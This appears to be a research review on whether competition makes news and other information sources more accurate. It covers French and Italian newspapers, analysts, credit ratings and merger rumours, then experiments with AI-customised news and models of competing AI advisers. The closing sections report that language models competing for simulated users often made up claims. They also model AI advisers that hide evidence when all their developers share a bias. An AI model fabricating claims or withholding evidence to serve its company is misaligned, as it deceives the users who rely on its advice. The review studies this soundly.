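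The new papers took most of their readers from existing ones. Existing papers lost nearly 20 per cent of their circulation, while total circulation in the county rose only slightly. The existing papers' revenue fell by 38 to 43 per cent, and they cut 19 to 35 per cent of their journalists. The average newsroom had 59 journalists, so it would lose 11 to 21 of them.

The new paper hired some of its journalists from the old one, and the total number of journalists in the county did not increase. Reporters there were now spread across more papers and often covered the same events, as the fixed-cost argument implies.

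In more recent data, from 2005 to 2012, an additional newspaper in a county was associated with papers that were 16 to 53 per cent smaller and had 25 to 32 per cent less hard news, which includes politics, economics and education. Turnout in mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional paper, or 30 voters in a city with an electorate of 10,000.

#### Why similar readers make it worse

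Nearly all the damage was in counties where people resembled one another. *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* explains this with a model in which readers differ in how much they will pay for a better newspaper. In a county where some people would pay two euros for a thorough paper and others only 50 cents for a thin one, a monopolist might sell only to the first group. A new paper can sell to the second, so the two papers share few readers and the better one can keep its reporters. In a county where everyone would pay one euro, the new paper has to sell much the same thing to the same people, so each paper ends up with half the readers and less to spend on reporting.

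Cagé measured similarity by the chance that two working-age residents belonged to different occupational groups in 1960. A new paper had little effect in the more varied counties, but in the more uniform ones the number of journalists at existing papers fell by half.

The uniform counties also had more farmers and labourers and fewer educated people. Cagé's estimates adjust for differences in education, occupation and population, but other differences between the counties could still affect the results. Newspaper owners also chose where to open, and they may have picked counties whose existing papers were about to decline for reasons that did not show in earlier trends.

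Many of the newspaper openings came just after the Second World War, when the French government closed papers accused of collaboration and the press started again almost from nothing. In the January 2014 draft of *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation*, about seven in ten of the times a county gained newspapers were before 1955. The published version treats these years separately because newspapers then were politically biased and had little advertising. It finds the pattern across uniform and varied counties in the more recent period.

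Smaller newsrooms are a drawback of competition, but they are not direct evidence of inaccuracy. Cagé does not recommend limiting the number of newspapers, because competition also protects a variety of views. She suggests giving news organisations better access to non-profit status and letting papers combine their business operations, the kind of arrangement that did well in the simulations of the 1924 market.

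### Why Italy may differ

In Italy, by contrast, an additional newspaper raised turnout in municipal elections by 0.46 percentage points. In *Meet the Press*, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2013) recorded which newspapers covered each Italian city of more than 15,000 people from 1993 to 2010. They measured how cities changed from just before to just after a paper started or stopped covering local news.

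City governments also seemed to work better. The speed at which cities collected the revenue they were due improved by 2.16 percentage points, or about 3 per cent. In cities whose mayors could stand for re-election, it improved by 4.66 points, which suggests that these mayors worked harder because voters were more likely to hear about their performance. Mayors who ran again were also 10.8 points more likely to win.

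The second or third newspaper in a city had effects about as large as the first. In the United States, however, *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, had found that an additional newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, but mainly when it was the first in its market. Cagé's French estimates exclude the effect of a first newspaper by design, because they compare places that have at least one paper with places that have more.

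Readership probably explains part of the contrast between France and Italy. A new Italian paper added 11 newspaper readers for every 100 people, whereas new French papers mostly took readers from existing ones. *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* suggests that Italian readers may have more varied tastes, which would make Italy resemble the French counties where competition did little harm. Nobody has tested this directly. Drago and colleagues did not measure newsroom size, so older Italian papers may have lost journalists too. If enough new people started reading, turnout could have risen even as each paper carried less news.

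The type of newcomer is a less likely explanation for the difference between the Italian and French results. Many of the Italian newcomers were local editions of papers from elsewhere, and about three-quarters of the French ones were likewise existing papers that had expanded into a neighbouring county. Italian local papers did have more effect than national ones, perhaps because they give more space to city politics.

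The Italian records have gaps, so Drago and colleagues assumed that a paper covering a province beyond its capital covered every city there with more than 15,000 people. Turnout is also a poor guide to accuracy, since people may vote because of a false story as readily as a true one. The improvement in revenue collection is better evidence, because it suggests that mayors expected journalists to notice how well they governed.

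### Television and Craigslist

Newspapers also compete with television. In *Media Competition and News Diets*, Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson (2020) studied how television affected American newspapers between 1944 and 1964. Television reached large, rich cities first, so simply comparing towns with and without it would mislead. A pause in licensing allowed a fairer comparison. From 1948 to 1952, the Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new stations, mainly because of engineering problems. Some mid-sized cities got a station just before this freeze, while similar ones had to wait until it ended.

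When television arrived, newspapers' circulation fell by 2.8 per cent and their subscription prices fell by 2.4 per cent. Together, these declines imply that revenue from readers fell by about 5 per cent. The amount of national advertising in newspapers fell by 3.1 per cent. Evening papers suffered most, because people could watch television at the time they used to read them.

Television stations mostly offered national news at first, but the 103 newspapers whose pages Angelucci and colleagues examined ran fewer local stories as well as fewer national ones, and did less original reporting. They attribute this to newspapers selling all their news as a package. Someone who bought a newspaper partly for its national news would pay less for the whole package after getting that news from television, which left less money for local reporters.

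The losses were modest, and the content figures come from only two issues of each paper a year. People who bought a television may also have learned more about national affairs than before. Earlier research by Gentzkow had found that turnout in congressional elections fell after television arrived, and one reason may be that television offered no similar replacement for local news.

Craigslist, a website where people post classified advertisements mostly for free, competed with newspapers for advertising but published no news. Its arrival therefore shows what happens when a paper loses revenue but gains no rival to expose its mistakes. In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin compared newspapers that had depended heavily on classified advertising with others that had not, before and after Craigslist came to their area. They report that the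 more dependent papers cut more of their newsroom staff, especially editors who covered politics, and published less political coverage.

Readership fell too, and people did not compensate by reading more news online or elsewhere. Voters in the affected areas became more partisan and gave more support to ideologically extreme candidates. Craigslist may not have caused all of these changes, because papers that depended on classified advertising also faced competition from websites for jobs and cars. But Craigslist opened city by city, which makes its effects easier to separate from those of sites that opened everywhere at once.

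### Closures and mergers

If a newspaper cuts reporters when a rival enters, it might hire more when a rival closes, but the French data make this hard to test. The surviving papers' circulation changed little when a rival closed. By then the failing paper had already lost many of its readers to them. In its last year, a closing paper sold about 75 per cent of its lifetime average, while a new paper began at 116 per cent of its own. Any benefit to the survivors would have built up gradually before the closure, so it is hard to separate from whatever was causing the other paper to fail.

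The effect of a merger depends on whether the papers compete. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied three changes of ownership between 2000 and 2005 and found no clear sign that the newly acquired papers moved towards their new owners' usual slant. Their estimates imply that if one company owned every paper in their sample, differences in slant would shrink by only about 4 per cent. But most of these papers served different cities, so common ownership would remove little competition.

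In the simulations of the 1924 market, having a single owner for two papers in the same city reduced diversity, probably because the second paper would have taken many of its readers from the first. Concentrated ownership seems to have had the opposite effect in radio. *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* describes work by Berry and Waldfogel, who found that it increased the variety of programmes. An owner with several stations has a reason to give each a different format, so that they don't compete for the same listeners. A newspaper monopolist can avoid competing with itself by publishing only one paper.

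Common ownership also matters more if the owner wants political influence. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated how far each cable news channel could have moved the 2008 presidential vote by changing its slant. CNN, the most powerful, could have shifted the vote by about 19 percentage points by moving from its most pro-Democratic position to its most pro-Republican one. A single owner of CNN, Fox and MSNBC could have shifted it by 29 points. Martin and Yurukoglu call this a worst case, because it assumes an owner who cares only about votes and is willing to lose viewers to get them. It also assumes that viewers would not turn to other sources.

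### Counting the errors

These studies measure slant, newsroom size, the amount of coverage or turnout, and none counts false statements. Few studies of news competition measure errors at all. Errors can change independently of these other measures. For example, a newspaper that dismisses half its reporters and reprints press releases may look less slanted than before but make more errors.

Counting errors is expensive, but researchers can do it by asking sources to check the stories that cite them. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people cited in local news and feature stories in 14 American newspapers. They found errors in 61 per cent of the stories, one of the highest rates in about seventy years of such research.

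Some of these errors were factual, such as a wrong name, date or quotation, and a researcher could check them. In other cases the source thought the story had exaggerated something or left out something important, and a source who dislikes a story has reason to say so. The method also misses errors the source did not know about and scandals the paper never covered. Its advantage is that the people in a story know far more about it than other readers do, so they get feedback on the paper's accuracy that most readers never receive. Maier found that the more errors they saw, the less credible they thought the newspaper.

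Maier's study of errors and credibility was not designed to test the effect of competition, and its fourteen newspapers would be too few to do so. But researchers could send the same questionnaire to sources in towns where a second paper had recently opened and in similar towns where none had. Some sources would still complain unfairly, but if they did so equally often in both groups of towns, the difference in error rates would show the second paper's effect.

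## Analysts, credit ratings and merger rumours: markets where accuracy can be scored

Researchers can count errors more easily in some financial markets than in most news coverage, because they can check predictions against later events. They can compare analysts' forecasts with the profits companies announce, credit ratings with whether borrowers repay their bonds or default, and newspaper reports of possible takeovers with whether a bid follows.

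### Earnings forecasts after brokerages merged

Brokerage firms employ analysts to forecast the earnings of companies whose shares their clients trade. These forecasts are usually too high, because companies avoid giving investment-banking business to a brokerage whose analyst is pessimistic about them. In *Competition and Bias* (2010), Hong and Kacperczyk tested whether competition reduces this supply-driven bias.

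They measured bias as the forecast minus the actual earnings per share, divided by the previous year's share price. The average was about 2.8 per cent. If a company's shares were priced at $50 the previous year and it went on to earn $2 a share, a bias of that size would mean a forecast of about $3.40.

Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 mergers of brokerage firms between 1984 and 2005. When both firms had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one, so the company lost an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. Simply comparing companies that many analysts follow with companies that few follow would be misleading, because analysts tend not to cover companies they feel gloomy about. When Paine Webber bought Kidder Peabody at the end of 1994, the two firms had analysts covering 234 of the same companies. They employed 101 analysts between them before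 the merger and 57 afterwards.

On average, the affected companies lost about one analyst out of 21. Compared with similar companies, the bias in their forecasts rose by 0.13 percentage points, or 6.5 cents on a $50 share. The average hides a large difference between companies:

| Analysts covering the company before the merger | Increase in bias (percentage points) | On a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
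| Five or fewer | 0.78 | 39 cents |
| Six to twenty | 0.17 | 8.5 cents |
| More than twenty | 0.03 (indistinguishable from zero) | 1.5 cents |

The overall estimate is imprecise, but bias rose after twelve of the fifteen mergers. It rose by almost as much among analysts at other brokerages, so the increase can't be explained just by merged firms dismissing their more pessimistic analysts.

Both the bribery model and the argument for independent sources predict this pattern. When few analysts cover a company, it has fewer people to win over, and each departure is more likely to remove the one who would have spoken out. Hong and Kacperczyk give the example of Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at a lower-tier brokerage who warned in October 2007 that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its subprime mortgage holdings. More than twenty analysts covered Citibank, and others then reported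 the same bad news. Analysts' careers are further evidence, because optimistic analysts were more likely to move to a larger brokerage, and optimism helped most among those who covered companies with few other analysts.

Less bias does not always mean smaller errors. If a company earns $2 a share and two analysts forecast $1 and $3, their average is exactly right but each is wrong by a dollar. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* points out that losing a competitor could make the remaining analysts' errors larger, because they might do less research, or smaller, because they might feel freer to depart from the consensus and use what they know.

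Jame, Markov and Wolfe studied the arrival of a rival instead of a departure, and measured errors as well as bias. The rival was Estimize, an open website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. After Estimize began covering a company, brokerage analysts' short-term forecasts for that company became less biased and more accurate. Bias fell most where few analysts had been competing and where Estimize's own forecasts were good.

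### Bond ratings after Fitch grew

Credit ratings run from AAA for the safest borrowers down to D for those in default. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, and investors see it for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business. Then Fitch, an old but much smaller agency, grew, partly through mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

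*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, Fitch's share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, water and road transport.

Where Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point gain in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after allowing for differences between firms. The increase in ratings was larger for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

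Investors who knew that every rating was one step too high could correct for it, but rules that limit pension funds to bonds above a certain grade would let the funds buy riskier bonds than intended. The ratings also became worse at separating safe firms from risky ones, which no uniform correction can fix. Where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch's share was high. These are raw figures, but the link between ratings and defaults still weakened by almost two-thirds when Becker and Milbourn adjusted for differences between industries, years and firms. However, the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults.

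Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable to rating agencies. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $1 million by inflating a rating, with a one-in-ten chance that exposure will destroy its future profits. If those profits are worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the agency stays honest. If a new rival cuts them to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million and inflating the rating becomes profitable. Rivals can also protect accuracy by showing customers who was right, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, but a third opinion on a bond does little to show whether the other two were wrong.

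The finding is disputed. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's borrowing or profits, but they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The weaker link between ratings and defaults is a separate result, but unobserved differences between industries could explain it too.

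### Who pays and who chooses

If both original findings are right, competition made forecasts more accurate and ratings less accurate. Becker and Milbourn point to differences in who pays and how quickly errors come to light. The markets also differ in who chooses the source and who benefits from a flattering answer.

| | Earnings forecasts | Corporate bond ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors, indirectly, though companies can reward optimism with banking business | The company that issues the bond |
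| Who chooses the source | Investors decide whose forecasts to use | The company decides whose rating to buy |
| When errors show | When the company reports its earnings | When a company defaults, often years later, if it ever does |
| Who gains from flattery | The company, while investors who believe it can lose money | The company, and investors who already own the bond |

A company's choice of rating agency matters less for corporate bonds than the table suggests. Moody's and S&P rate almost all publicly issued American corporate bonds whether or not the company pays, so a company can't escape a bad rating by refusing to buy it, and can only add one from Fitch. Sellers of mortgage-backed securities and similar products have more power, because an agency can't rate these without information the seller controls.

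Payment seems more important, but it doesn't explain everything. A study of insurance companies' ratings, which Becker and Milbourn cite, found that ratings improved when S&P began to compete with the only established agency, A.M. Best. The effect of a new competitor can also vary within one market. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient itself, so the older agencies were not simply copying it. Pressure from regulators also made agencies less tempted to win business with generous ratings.

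Slow feedback makes it harder to punish an agency for a bad rating. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before they mature, and one default does not prove a rating wrong, since even a fairly safe firm sometimes fails. But slow feedback does not necessarily make competition harmful. After the brokerage mergers, analysts also raised their forecasts of companies' long-term growth. Relative to the usual spread of such forecasts, the increase was about twice as large as for annual earnings. Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that competition may matter more when a forecast is hard to verify. They could not compare the growth forecasts with actual growth, so this is weaker evidence than their main result.

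The benefit of competition among analysts is therefore better established than the harm among rating agencies, because Estimize's arrival supports the benefit and Bae and colleagues' reply casts doubt on the harm. The four differences in the table also occur together, so the two original studies can't show which matters most.

Earnings forecasts resemble news about a company or government that wants to hide something that readers want to know. Bond ratings are more like news from a paper that depends on advertising from the companies it covers. Rating agencies once charged the people who used their ratings, but they switched to charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it easy to pass ratings around without paying.

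Neither market is much like partisan news. There, the reader who enjoys hearing that a favourite politician is innocent is also the one who chooses the outlet, and usually loses no money if the story is false. Some investors are in a similar position, because a downgrade lowers the value of bonds they already own. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that the quality of ratings has "surprisingly few friends".

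### Merger rumours in the press

On 2 September 1993 the *Seattle Times* asked on its front page whether General Electric might buy Boeing, the city's best-known company, but General Electric never made a bid. A reader complained that the paper had run the story only to sell copies, and said the newspaper box outside his workplace was empty for the first time he could remember.

*Rumor Has It* (Ahern and Sosyura, 2015) traced 501 merger rumours from 2000 to 2011 to the first article that reported each one. It counted a rumour as accurate if anyone made a public bid for the company within a year, even if the deal later collapsed. Of the rumours, 33 per cent were accurate, and only 15 per cent named the right bidder. An article that correctly reported private talks was counted as inaccurate if the talks failed before a public bid, so the other 67 per cent were not all inventions.

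Newspapers favoured rumours about famous companies. More than 15 per cent of the companies in the rumours owned one of the world's most valuable brands, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the companies in actual mergers. Rumours about companies with such brands were also less likely to come true. If a rumour about a company without one had a 33 per cent chance of coming true, a similar rumour about a company with one had a chance of about 23 per cent.

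Ahern and Sosyura attribute this to competition for readers, who find famous companies more interesting. But they did not compare newspapers with many rivals to those with few. Famous companies may also attract more unfounded rumours, in which case a newspaper that applied the same standard to every rumour would still print more false ones about them.

About 39 per cent of the rumours that the *Wall Street Journal* and Dow Jones News Service broke came true, compared with fewer than 20 per cent for the *Los Angeles Times* and the *New York Times*'s blogs. A newspaper's circulation, age and type of ownership did not predict its accuracy, but reporters were right more often if they were older, had a journalism degree or specialised in the company's industry. Articles that used more words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were right less often.

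Merger rumours give readers the kind of feedback that should support a reputation for accuracy. It usually becomes clear within a year whether a rumour was true, and investors who believe a false one can lose money. Yet investors made only partial use of this feedback. On the day a rumour appeared, the target company's shares rose relative to the market by an average of 6.9 per cent if the rumour later proved accurate and 3.0 per cent if it didn't, so investors could tell the two apart to some extent. But when the rumour was inaccurate, the target's shares lost 2.7 per cent over the next twenty trading days, almost all of the initial gain.

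Investors also overlooked some journalists' records. Dennis Berman of the *Wall Street Journal* broke 24 of the rumours, more than anyone else, and 62.5 per cent of them came true. Share prices did not reflect this, though they partly reflected the record of Andrew Ross Sorkin of the *New York Times*, who was far better known but right 42 per cent of the time. Rumours in older papers with larger circulations also moved prices more, though they were no more accurate.

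Later research by Susan Shu and co-authors, described in Boston College's *Professor Susan Shu*, found that heavily tweeted merger rumours were no more likely than others to come true, so sharing on social media did not help investors pick out the true ones either. But the more people retweeted a rumour, the more it moved share prices for a time.

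## Experiments on what news readers want

Sales, ratings and retweets show what people chose, but not whether they wanted accuracy or agreement with their own views. Experimenters can separate these motives by changing what people believe about a source's accuracy or the direction of its slant, then seeing who still wants it.

### Adding a fact-check

A free fact-check shouldn't put off readers who care only about accuracy, because they can ignore it. Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021) tested this in *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* In early 2021, they offered about 4,100 Americans who had voted for Joe Biden a weekly newsletter with the three top stories from MSNBC, a liberal television channel, about Biden's economic rescue plan. The offer to half of them included a promise to check every story and flag inaccuracies.

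People expected the newsletter to be more accurate with the fact-check, but the sign-up rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher than the 49.7 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

The average effect was small, but readers reacted in opposite ways. Among people who called themselves very liberal, the fact-check cut sign-ups by 6.2 percentage points, from 59.7 per cent. Among everyone else it raised them by 4.5 points, from 45 per cent. The very liberal group also expected the checked newsletter to be more accurate, so some of them apparently rejected a more accurate newsletter because the checking might undermine stories they liked. When the stories came from Fox News, the fact-check raised sign-ups by 10 points, from 34.3 per cent.

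The split by ideology was not in the plan the researchers registered beforehand, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. They also dropped the 44 per cent of recruits who failed a simple attention check, and they recruited no Republicans.

The study also shows that readers can badly misjudge a source's accuracy. On average, people expected about 30 per cent of the MSNBC stories and 72 per cent of the Fox stories to contain a factual error. Chopra and colleagues found errors in 9.5 per cent and 11 per cent respectively. These counts come from a small number of stories and leave out slant by omission. Still, if liberals think most Fox stories contain errors, Fox would gain little credit with them by reducing its actual error rate from 11 per cent to 5 per cent.

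### Leaving out a fact that helps one side

In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) varied which party an outlet's omissions favoured. They used the *Boston Herald*, which only about 3 per cent of participants had read in the past year, so most had no firm views about it.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of proposed laws for Congress, had predicted that a Democratic bill for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* published one article that gave both figures and another that gave only the job losses. Chopra and colleagues told every participant about both predictions. They then told half of them about the article with both figures and half about the article with only the job losses, and offered everyone a free newsletter of *Herald* stories on economic policy.

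A second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan, which the same office expected to reduce the deficit but leave over 20 million more people without insurance. Its one-sided article mentioned only the people who would lose insurance. The two experiments had about 5,000 participants in total.

Between 16 and 19 per cent of people signed up after hearing about balanced coverage. The table shows how responses changed when people heard about one-sided coverage instead. It gives perceived accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

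| | Coverage favoured Republicans | Coverage favoured Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biden voters: perceived accuracy | −0.90 | −0.72 |
| Biden voters: sign-ups (percentage points) | −8.6 | −2.6 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Trump voters: perceived accuracy | −0.17 | −0.54 |
| Trump voters: sign-ups (percentage points) | +0.5 (indistinguishable from zero) | −5.2 |

The Trump voters saw little loss of accuracy when the *Herald*'s omission helped Republicans, so they may have kept signing up because they still thought the newsletter reliable. The Biden voters' choices are more informative, because they thought the newsletter much less accurate whichever party the omission helped, but clearly turned away from it only when the omission helped Republicans. A desire for accuracy can't easily explain that on its own. A desire for agreement can't either, because neither group became clearly keener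 on a newsletter that favoured its own side.

From these responses, Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy carries about 41 per cent of the weight in people's choices and agreement about 59 per cent. The estimate is very uncertain, and the figure for accuracy could plausibly be from 19 to 63 per cent. Among Biden voters without a college degree, agreement seemed to carry almost all the weight, while those with a degree weighted the two motives more equally.

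Readers might also accept omissions because they are short of time and want a like-minded paper to pick out the facts that matter most to them. When Chopra and colleagues asked a separate group why the *Herald* had reported only one figure, 54 per cent mentioned political bias and only 2 per cent gave this kind of explanation. However, people may not be aware of all their motives.

If readers want both accuracy and agreement, an outlet can lose customers by slanting the news against their views but may lose few by slanting it toward them. Chopra and colleagues warn that rules to increase competition could therefore backfire. But their participants had just learned exactly what the *Herald* left out. Ordinary readers seldom learn what an outlet omits unless a rival tells them, so the experiment doesn't show how much slant would remain in a market where rivals regularly expose it.

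### The same story in several versions

With AI, a publisher can offer every reader a different version of the same article. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, built an app that did this with stories from the Associated Press, an American news agency. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a regular summary of each story and then rewrote it to be, for example, more liberal, more conservative, more negative or less complex. One story was about Republican lawmakers who objected to some of President Trump's cuts to government. The conservative headline described them as balancing "Support for Trump Reforms with Local Concerns", while the liberal version said the plan faced "Bipartisan Criticism for Overreach".

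The researchers told the AI to keep the facts the same, and it mostly did. An automated comparison of 59,092 article versions matched about 96 per cent of the core facts. Mismatches were more common when the AI changed the mood of a story. The more positive versions left out about 9 per cent of the regular versions' core facts, and about 8 per cent of the core facts in the more negative versions had no match in the regular ones.

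To find out whether people wanted this choice, Chopra and colleagues offered the app to 5,005 Americans in December 2024. Of those who heard that they could adjust the articles, 9.6 per cent downloaded the app and logged in, compared with 6.8 per cent of those offered the same app without that feature. The political versions and a "Facts Only" version, which removed opinions and judgments, attracted about the same number of people. Few people used the app for long, and even on the first day users averaged about two minutes in it.

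A separate experiment gave 3,478 people more experience of the app. For ten days, the researchers paid them a dollar for each day they read at least three articles. Some could choose political versions and some could choose Facts Only. The rest got a single version, chosen at random, and did not know that others existed.

When political versions were available, Democrats spent 24 per cent of their time in the liberal one and Republicans spent 25 per cent in the conservative one. Hardly anyone read the other side's version. Both groups spent more time in the regular version (38 to 39 per cent), but that was the default. When Facts Only replaced the political versions, people spent 46 per cent of their time in it and only 18 per cent in the regular version, so they were not simply staying with the default. Democrats and Republicans used Facts Only about equally.

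The result suggests that many people would choose less opinionated news if it were clearly labelled. But nobody in the experiment could choose between Facts Only and a version slanted their own way, and some of the people who picked Facts Only might have preferred the slanted version. "Facts Only" is also a flattering label that a partisan channel could use. Since all the versions reported largely the same facts, the experiment measured demand for a neutral tone more than for accurate reporting.

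People who could choose a version of their news were more satisfied with it, by 0.19 standard deviations when the choice included Facts Only and by 0.09 when it included the political versions. Much of this gain came from avoiding versions they disliked. People who received only the regular version were about as satisfied as those who could choose. An ordinary news app might therefore gain less from offering a choice than these averages suggest.

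Having a choice of versions had no detectable effect on what people knew or how polarised they were. In a 15-question quiz on stories from the app, people without a choice got about eight right, and those with a choice did no better. This is unsurprising, since everyone had access to the same stories, but it means that satisfied readers were no better informed.

The readers were also unusual. Chopra and colleagues began with 17,854 people from an online survey panel, and only those interested in an AI news app went on to download it. Those who did were younger, more educated and more likely to be Democrats than Americans in general.

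### Clicks and considered choices

The same experiment shows why an outlet can misread its audience if it looks only at clicks. After the payments stopped, people who could choose among labelled versions spent only about 1 per cent of their time in the more negative one. People who had received a single unlabelled version spent about as much time in the app whichever version they had, but those with negative news were less satisfied than those with Facts Only.

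An editor who saw only this second group's reading times would see no harm from negativity. Because news is an experience good, the outlet has already recorded the visit by the time a reader regrets it. An alarming headline may also tempt people to read something they would have avoided if they had stopped to think.

Capozza and colleagues describe several studies that found a similar gap. In tests of real headlines, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3 per cent, so a story that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw 1,023. Another study examined the feeds of 715 American users of the social network X. Posts from accounts they followed reflected the values they said they held, but the ranking system tended to promote posts that expressed different values.

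What readers will pay for differs from what gets their attention. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer studied readers who reached a paywall at more or less random times and looked at which articles led them to subscribe. According to Capozza and colleagues' review, readers were willing to pay for news on subjects such as local politics and public health, and attention data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism. A newspaper that competes for clicks may therefore cut reporting that would persuade people to subscribe.

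Rewarding writers for attention can also reduce what readers learn. In one experiment that Capozza and colleagues describe, German journalists wrote more negative and emotional headlines when they could earn money by attracting attention. These headlines drew more readers, but the readers learned less. In another, American freelancers with an incentive to attract attention wrote less informative summaries of scientific studies, and more people clicked on them.

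However, people don't always choose plain facts when they have time to think. Capozza and colleagues also cite a study in which American television viewers across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news even when the researchers paid them for learning objective facts. Viewers may consider opinion programmes informative, in which case someone who wants accuracy could still choose a partisan host.

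### When readers learn how hard fakes are to spot

The newsletters and the app were free, so these experiments can't show whether anyone would pay for accuracy. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with paying subscribers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily.

In February and March 2025, 17,199 of the newspaper's readers took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. In one, readers had to spot AI-generated images in three pairs of pictures. They got 28 per cent of the answers right, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing among four possible answers. In the other, readers had to say in which countries real news photographs had been taken, and they got 88 per cent right.

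Readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation and trusted every outlet and platform in the survey a little less. Their trust in the *Süddeutsche* fell by about 0.02 points, from 2.91 out of 3. But over the next three days they visited its website 2.5 per cent more often than the other group. After five months, about 29 in every 1,000 had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 40 in the other group.

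Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI makes all sources less reliable, but a good newspaper can filter out some of the fakes. Suppose a reader thinks 1 per cent of the pictures in the *Süddeutsche* are fake, and 5 per cent of those on Instagram. After the quiz, the reader raises these estimates to 2 and 25 per cent. The reader now trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 4 percentage points to 23. In such a market, fakes elsewhere make a reputation for accuracy more valuable.

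Two results count against the explanation that people came back to the website because a difficult quiz is engaging. In the comparison group, people who found their quiz hard behaved no differently from those who found it easy. The AI quiz also had no effect on visits to sports articles, where readers have less reason to worry about fakes.

The increase in visits came from heavy readers, who were already visiting about eleven times a day. Light readers did not visit more. The AI quiz made people less likely to cancel their subscriptions, but it did not change how much they told Campante and colleagues they would pay for news, so a survey alone would not have detected the effect on subscriptions. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no lasting increase in concern about misinformation.

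It is also unclear how well readers can recognise the accuracy they are paying for. They may do better with written news than with pictures. Capozza and colleagues report that in Angelucci and Prat's surveys, 47 per cent of Americans confidently picked the true version of a major political story over an invented one, and only 3 per cent confidently picked the invention. The other half were unsure. A trusted newspaper could be useful to such people, but 94 per cent of those who took the *Süddeutsche* quizzes already subscribed to one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether people who get their news from Instagram or TikTok would start paying for a newspaper if they learned how hard fakes are to spot.

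## Models and simulations of competing AI systems

Economists built most of their models of competing sources with newspapers in mind. Computer scientists have since asked the same questions about AI. Some have written mathematical models of AI companies that compete for users, with fairly encouraging results. Others have had language models compete for simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, and found that the language models often produced made-up claims.

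### A doctor with several biased advisers

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether a person can get good advice from several AI models if each also serves someone else's interests. Their main example is a doctor who consults models from rival drug makers. Each model aims for good treatment but also favours its own company's drug.

Suppose three companies have one drug each. Each company scores an outcome by the patient's benefit, plus 3 points if the doctor prescribes its drug. Whichever drug the doctor chooses, exactly one company gets the 3 points, so the average of the three scores is always the patient's benefit plus 1. The biases cancel out, and the average ranks the drugs just as the doctor would.

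The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' goals must be close to the user's goals, though no single company's goals have to be. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull.

The doctor does not need to average the models' answers, because competition gives the companies a reason to have their models reveal the evidence. Each company decides how its model will behave, knowing that the doctor will see how all of them behave. Suppose the models hide evidence, and patients get worse treatment than they could have had. The companies still share 3 bonus points, so their combined score is lower than it would be if the doctor knew the truth. At least one company would therefore gain by having its model reveal the evidence. This means that hiding it cannot be an equilibrium, so the doctor does as well as with a perfectly honest adviser.

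Collina and colleagues prove three main versions of this result. The first and most basic applies if a perfect adviser could teach the user the best choice. The second allows for users who sometimes choose badly, but it requires the user's information to overlap with the models' information. The third covers a user who compares all the models and relies only on the best. In the first and third versions, the user loses at most twice the gap between the weighted average and the user's own goals.

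The guarantee weakens if all the companies have the same bias. Suppose some patients would do best with rest, which nobody sells. The companies' average score is now 1 point higher for any drug than for rest. If rest is better for these patients by half a point, and each company's drug goes to a third of them, every company would lose by revealing that rest is better. Milgrom and Roberts's condition, that some source must want each fact known, fails here too. Similarly, if every AI company would benefit from weak regulation of AI, competition among them gives none of them a reason to bring up the evidence for strict rules.

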